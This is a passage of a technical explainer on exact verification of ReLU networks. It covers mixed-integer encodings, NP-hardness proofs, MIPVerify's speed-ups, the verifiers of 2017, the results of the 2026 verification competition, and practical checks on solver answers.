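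Preparation time matters as well as solving time. For 100 images on the fifth network, the two together take about 5.2 hours with quick limits and 6.1 hours with exact ones, but the exact limits yield ten more proven optima. For only a few queries, the quick limits are clearly better.

### Why the time grows

Each additional unstable neuron can double the number of branches to search. The 24 hidden neurons of the smallest network have about 17 million on/off combinations, and 70 neurons have about 10²¹. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes the same exponential growth in the search trees of specialized verifiers, which slow it by recomputing the limits after each split. CPLEX discards most branches early, however, and on the smallest network it explored an average of 1,903 branching nodes without tightening and 552 with it.

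No known method avoids exponential growth in every case, and there probably isn't one, because the problem is NP-hard. If an algorithm always solved it in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size), we could use that algorithm to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time too. NP is the class of yes/no problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a compact proof for networks with a single hidden layer. It starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1. Each term in a clause has the value of its input, or 1 minus that value if the clause says "not". Every clause gets four neurons:

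- three that compute max(0, value − 1/2), one for each term, with output weight 2/3
- one that computes max(0, average value − 1/3), with output weight −1.

When all inputs are 0 or 1, a clause with no true term adds 0 to the output, and a clause with one, two or three true terms adds 1/3. Soltanalian proves that rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. With m clauses, the network's maximum is therefore m/3 if some assignment satisfies the formula, and lower otherwise. Anyone who could always find that maximum quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

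As a check, Soltanalian built such networks, with 72 to 188 ReLUs each, from 18 random formulas and maximized them with a big-M program. The results matched an exhaustive search of the assignments up to rounding error, which is also independent evidence that the encoding gives correct answers.

Adversarial queries are no easier in the worst case. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that deciding whether some allowed input produces an allowed output is NP-hard, even with one layer and simple conditions on the inputs and outputs. If such an input is found, running the network on it is enough to confirm the answer. But a certificate requires proving that no such input exists, and no comparably short proof of this is known in general.

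Soltanalian shows that exact verification can remain hard after small random changes to all of a network's weights and biases. Under a standard assumption about randomized algorithms, no exact verifier has a polynomial expected running time on every network altered in this way. The theorem concerns the worst starting network, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

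None of these results depends on the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption that 3-SAT takes time growing at least like 2^(cn) for n variables and some constant c above 0. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a faster algorithm, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. Some sharper claims did depend on it, including the claim in Froese, Grillo and colleagues' *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) that simple enumeration methods for certain network properties are essentially optimal. The new algorithm's running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so 3-SAT remains hard in the sense used here. The algorithm also brings no practical speed-up, because Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer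 than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

NP-hardness also doesn't determine how long a particular query will take. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report that better algorithms and hardware have made mixed-integer solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. They put the practical limit of such encodings at a few thousand ReLUs, far above the 104 neurons that took Fischetti and Jo an hour or more.

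The range of allowed inputs also affects how large a network the program can handle. Fischetti and Jo let every pixel take any value from black to white, which leaves more neurons unstable than allowing only small changes to one image. This is partly why MIPVerify could handle much larger networks.

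## Choosing an exact verifier and checking its answer

### The exact verifiers of 2017

Between February and November 2017, at least five other groups published exact methods for ReLU networks. They all search over which neurons are on and which are off, but differ in the query they answer and how they rule out branches.

In *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, Lomuscio and Maganti (2017) check whether any allowed input can produce a given kind of output. They encode the network as a mixed-integer program with no objective, a method known as NSVerify. Any solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds. Cheng and colleagues measured how much disturbance a classifier tolerates. They ran solvers in parallel and got an almost linear speed-up with the number of processor cores, up to a limit.

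*Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for computing the guaranteed range of a network's output. The method finds a local minimum by gradient descent, eliminates it, and continues searching until no better value remains. Fischetti and Jo proposed a similar combination of gradient search and an exact solver but did not test it.

*Reluplex* (2017) instead builds on solvers for logical formulas that contain arithmetic. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, by letting a ReLU's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU equation and fixing the violations as it runs. It may have to split some neurons into an "on" case and an "off" case, but *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that many neurons never need to be split. *Reluplex* tested its method on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that uses 45 networks of 300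 neurons each to advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision.

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) compares this kind of search with that of a mixed-integer solver, whose relaxation puts a sloping upper limit on each unstable neuron's output. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, leaves that limit out. Its subproblems are simpler but rule out fewer possibilities, so it may have to split more neurons.

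Tjeng and colleagues found MIPVerify 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that gives a digit a chosen wrong label. They measured the size of a change by the largest change to any single pixel. They took the Reluplex times from another group's paper, so the hardware may have differed, but that is unlikely to explain a speedup of 100 times or more. The networks were small, with two or three hidden layers of 20 neurons.

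### How MIPVerify saves time

MIPVerify uses the same big-M encoding as Fischetti and Jo, except that its 0-1 variable is reversed. Its speed comes from three choices about the limits on each neuron.

The Fischetti–Jo encoding keeps separate lower and upper limits on each neuron's pre-activation. NSVerify and the methods of Cheng et al. and Dutta et al. use one constant for both directions, which must be at least as large as the larger limit in magnitude. If a pre-activation lies between −4 and 0.5, for example, the relaxation with separate limits allows an output of up to 0.44 when the pre-activation is 0. With a single constant of 4, it allows up to 2, which is four times the neuron's largest possible output.

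It computes the limits only over the images that the query allows, which leaves fewer neurons unstable.

Finally, MIPVerify tightens bounds in stages. It first applies interval arithmetic. If this shows that a neuron is always on or always off, MIPVerify stops there, because a more precise bound would not improve the program. It solves linear programs only for the remaining neurons. Similarly, if the highest possible score for one digit is below the lowest possible score for another, the program can leave out the first digit.

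Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect of each choice by removing the choices one at a time. Their test network had two convolutional layers (which apply the same small filters across the whole image), a layer of 100 neurons, and 4,804 ReLUs in total. They asked whether any change of at most 0.1 per pixel could make the network misclassify an MNIST digit.

| Version | Computing limits | Solving | Total per image | Timed out |
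|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MIPVerify | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s | 0% |
| Without progressive tightening | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 7.77 s | 0% |
| Without the restricted input region | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 57.96 s | 0.47% |
| Without separate limits | 4,465.11 s | 133.03 s | 4,598.15 s | 3.00% |

The full version spent nearly all its time computing bounds. The solver then finished without branching on more than 95 percent of the images.

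The 57.96 seconds excludes 3,593 seconds spent once on limits that hold for every image. This adds 0.36 seconds per image when spread over the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set, but it would make up most of the total time for a single image.

Without separate limits, computing the limits took over a thousand times longer than in the full version. This is probably because loose constraints in the early layers also loosen the limits in later layers, so many more neurons need a linear program.

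### Was it ten times faster than Fischetti and Jo?

From these results, Tjeng and colleagues expected MIPVerify to be at least ten times faster than Fischetti and Jo's method, which used separate limits but not the restricted region. The relevant times are 57.96 seconds without the restricted region and 3.52 seconds with it, a factor of about 16.

This is an estimate, because Fischetti and Jo had published no code and nobody ran the two programs side by side. The version without the restricted region only approximates their method, since it computed bounds with linear programs instead of mixed-integer ones and used Gurobi instead of CPLEX. The network had also been trained to resist small changes, which makes many of its neurons stable within a small region, so an ordinary network would probably gain less.

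More importantly, Tjeng and colleagues timed a different query, a yes/no check with a fixed limit of 0.1 per pixel. In their main query, Fischetti and Jo minimize the total change and let any pixel go from black to white, so the search has no fixed region to exploit at the start. The estimate is therefore plausible for fixed-size checks, including Fischetti and Jo's variant with a cap of 0.2 per pixel, but the ablation does not support it for their main query.

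One way to create a region is to run a gradient attack first. If the attack finds an adversarial example with a total change of 3, the smallest change cannot exceed 3, and the user can add that condition before computing the limits. Another way, which Tjeng and colleagues point out, is to narrow down the smallest change with a series of fixed-size checks. If 0.1 is safe and 0.2 is not, the next check is at 0.15.

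The checks closest to the answer are the hardest in such a series. In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that these checks tend to take prohibitively long. They had SYMPHONY, an open-source mixed-integer solver, reuse its search tree and other results from an earlier check. This reduced the running time in most cases and solved some problems that had timed out from a fresh start. They do not present SYMPHONY's baseline speed as state of the art.

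### Why unstable neurons matter more than size

The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues verified had 107,496 ReLUs, compared with 70 for the largest in Fischetti and Jo's main timing tests. Most of the 107,496 ReLUs did not affect the search.

| Network | ReLUs | Possibly unstable | Wrong labels ruled out early (of 9) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network, CIFAR-10 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.9 | 15.2 s |
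| Large convolutional, MNIST | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46.3 s |
| Small convolutional, MNIST, trained with proven bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, MNIST, trained on attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 135.7 s |
| One hidden layer, MNIST | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312.4 s |

(CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes. The counts are averages over the test images.)

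The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but one took almost 40 times as long to verify as the other. The slower one was trained with adversarial examples found by a gradient attack, while the faster one was trained to minimize a proven bound on the worst-case error. The faster network had fewer than a quarter as many unstable neurons.

Solve time depends on more than the number of unstable neurons. The networks with 500 and 48,064 ReLUs have about the same number of unstable neurons, yet the smaller one took nearly seven times as long. The limits alone ruled out about seven of the nine wrong digits for the larger network but none for the smaller one, so the solver had to consider all nine.

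Removing small weights made the 500-ReLU network easier to verify. When Tjeng and colleagues zeroed 80 percent of the weights in its first layer and 25 percent in its second, time-outs fell from 16.5 to 3.2 percent of images, and the ordinary test error rose only from 4.18 to 4.22 percent.

For the largest network, the solver timed out on 0.31 percent of the test images. However, the network misclassified 72.93 percent of the test images before any change, and for those there is nothing to prove. The time-outs come to about 1.1 percent of the images the network classified correctly.

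For the network in the ablation, MIPVerify reached a definite answer on every test image. The exact adversarial error at a perturbation of 0.1 was 4.38 percent, which is the share of images that the network misclassified either unchanged or after some allowed change. This was the first exact figure of its kind for an MNIST classifier. A strong gradient attack had found errors on 4.11 percent of the images, missing 27 vulnerable images in 10,000. The best earlier proof had shown only that the error was at most 5.82 percent.

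The choice of solver affects such results. With the open-source solver Cbc, the average time rose from 3.52 to 18.92 seconds, and because some runs timed out, the error could only be bounded between 4.30 and 4.82 percent. With GLPK, another open-source solver, the bounds were 3.50 and 7.30 percent.

### What to use in 2026

Most verifiers no longer pass the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools combine bound propagation on graphics processors (GPUs) with branch and bound.

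Bound propagation encloses each neuron's value between two linear functions of the input. When every input has its own fixed range, the verifier can find a linear function's minimum with simple arithmetic. It evaluates the function at the center of the ranges, then subtracts each coefficient's absolute value times half the width of its input's range. For 2a − b with both inputs between 0 and 1, that gives 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = −1. If the resulting bounds don't prove the property, the verifier splits an unstable neuron into its "on" and "off" cases and repeats the calculation for each. A GPU can process many cases at once.

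These limits may be looser than those from a full linear program, but they take far less time to compute. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) compared its own GPU procedure for tightening limits with Gurobi inside the same search. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round, even when stopped after ten iterations, while the GPU procedure took 0.0028 seconds with similar accuracy.

Their procedure is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition with 2,344.0 points out of a possible 2,400 in the main track. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems. For smaller networks, it still uses a mixed-integer program and gets the limits on each neuron from bound propagation. The runner-up, vibecheck, scored 2,278.6 and also includes mixed-integer solving. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. PyRAT came third with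 1,813.6.

Someone with many checks to run can start with a simpler tool. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, tries a gradient attack and then bound propagation without branching. It solved 1,551 of the problems, or 46 percent.

Even the winner, α,β-CROWN, leaves some checks unresolved. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organizers, ran it on 60,000 robustness checks for six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per check. It timed out on 2,994 of them, about 5 percent, and on 14.3 percent of the checks for the worst network. Kaulen had trained all six networks with a method meant to make them provably robust, so ordinary networks of that size would probably be harder to verify.

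α,β-CROWN is the natural first choice for a fixed-size robustness check on anything but a very small network. It works best with a GPU, and some problems require a Gurobi license. The encoding is still convenient for Fischetti and Jo's own queries on small networks, because a mixed-integer solver optimizes directly and reports a gap if it runs out of time. The competition's problems, by contrast, are yes/no questions. To maximize a neuron's output with a yes/no verifier, the user has to ask repeatedly whether the output can exceed some value. If the maximum lies between 0 and 8, ten such questions locate it to within 0.008.

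The first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's language for stating properties, could not express conditions that link several pixels, such as a limit on the total change. Version 2.0, released in 2026, can express more general constraints such as these, and the competing tools could handle most of the problems written in it.

Users who stay with the mixed-integer approach can save time by checking similar images together. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) extended MIPVerify's encoding to do this in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. If the joint proof fails, their program separates out the image most likely to be vulnerable and continues with the rest. This was 2.3 times faster on average than checking images one by one.

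### Checking an answer

The first thing to check is the solver's status. "Optimal" or "infeasible" settles the query, but a time-out does not, and software can fail to distinguish them. The teaching version of NSVerify by Liu and colleagues reports that a property holds whenever the status is anything other than "optimal". That works if the solver always finishes, but with a time limit it would report a time-out as proof that the property holds.

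The big-M constants are also worth checking, since one may be too small to be valid. The conversion procedure used by Bosman and colleagues inserts 100 when it finds no upper limit for a variable, which is safe only if the variable never exceeds 100.

Constants that are too large cause a different error. Solvers typically treat a value within about 0.00001 of a whole number as whole, so z = 0.99999 counts as 1. With M⁺ = 10,000, the constraint x ≤ M⁺(1 − z) then allows a neuron that should be off to output up to 0.1.

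The user should run the returned input through the original network, in the software that will be used in practice, and recompute the scores and the size of the change. Image files usually store only 256 brightness levels, so the user should round the pixels to those levels before doing this check.

Rounding matters most for the smallest-change query, because its solution normally lies on the edge of what the conditions allow. If the condition is only that the wrong label scores at least as high as the right one, the two scores may be tied, and a tiny numerical error can reverse the result. Fischetti and Jo's factor of 1.2 protects against this as long as the scores are not close to zero. A rerun might give a ratio of 1.1999, but the image would still be misclassified.

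A rerun cannot confirm a certificate. The proof behind it also assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers, while a deployed network rounds at every step. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) found that MIPVerify and every other verifier they tested wrongly certified networks whose behavior depended on the arithmetic of the deployment environment.

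The 2026 competition tightened its own rules on rounding. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the conditions by a small tolerance. This could make two contradictory answers correct, with one tool proving the original property and another finding a counterexample only to the loosened one. Under the new rule, the input has to satisfy the original conditions exactly. The organizers then run it through the network with a fixed version of standard software and sort the result:

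- If the output also violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed a proof loses 150 points. A correct answer earns 10.
- If the output does so only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool gets full points, but the result does not count against tools that claimed a proof.

Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, none for vibecheck, and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Agate had 955, partly because a late bug corrupted its counterexamples, an error that a rerun would expose.

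A false proof is harder to catch, because the organizers usually learn of it only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. Two of the competition's problem sets address this. One includes hidden counterexamples that gradient attacks are unlikely to find, and the other encodes logical formulas whose answers are known in advance. Eventually, the organizers want to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, users who depend on a certificate can run a second verifier that works differently, or ask for a proof with a small safety margin so that the result doesn't depend on the last few digits.
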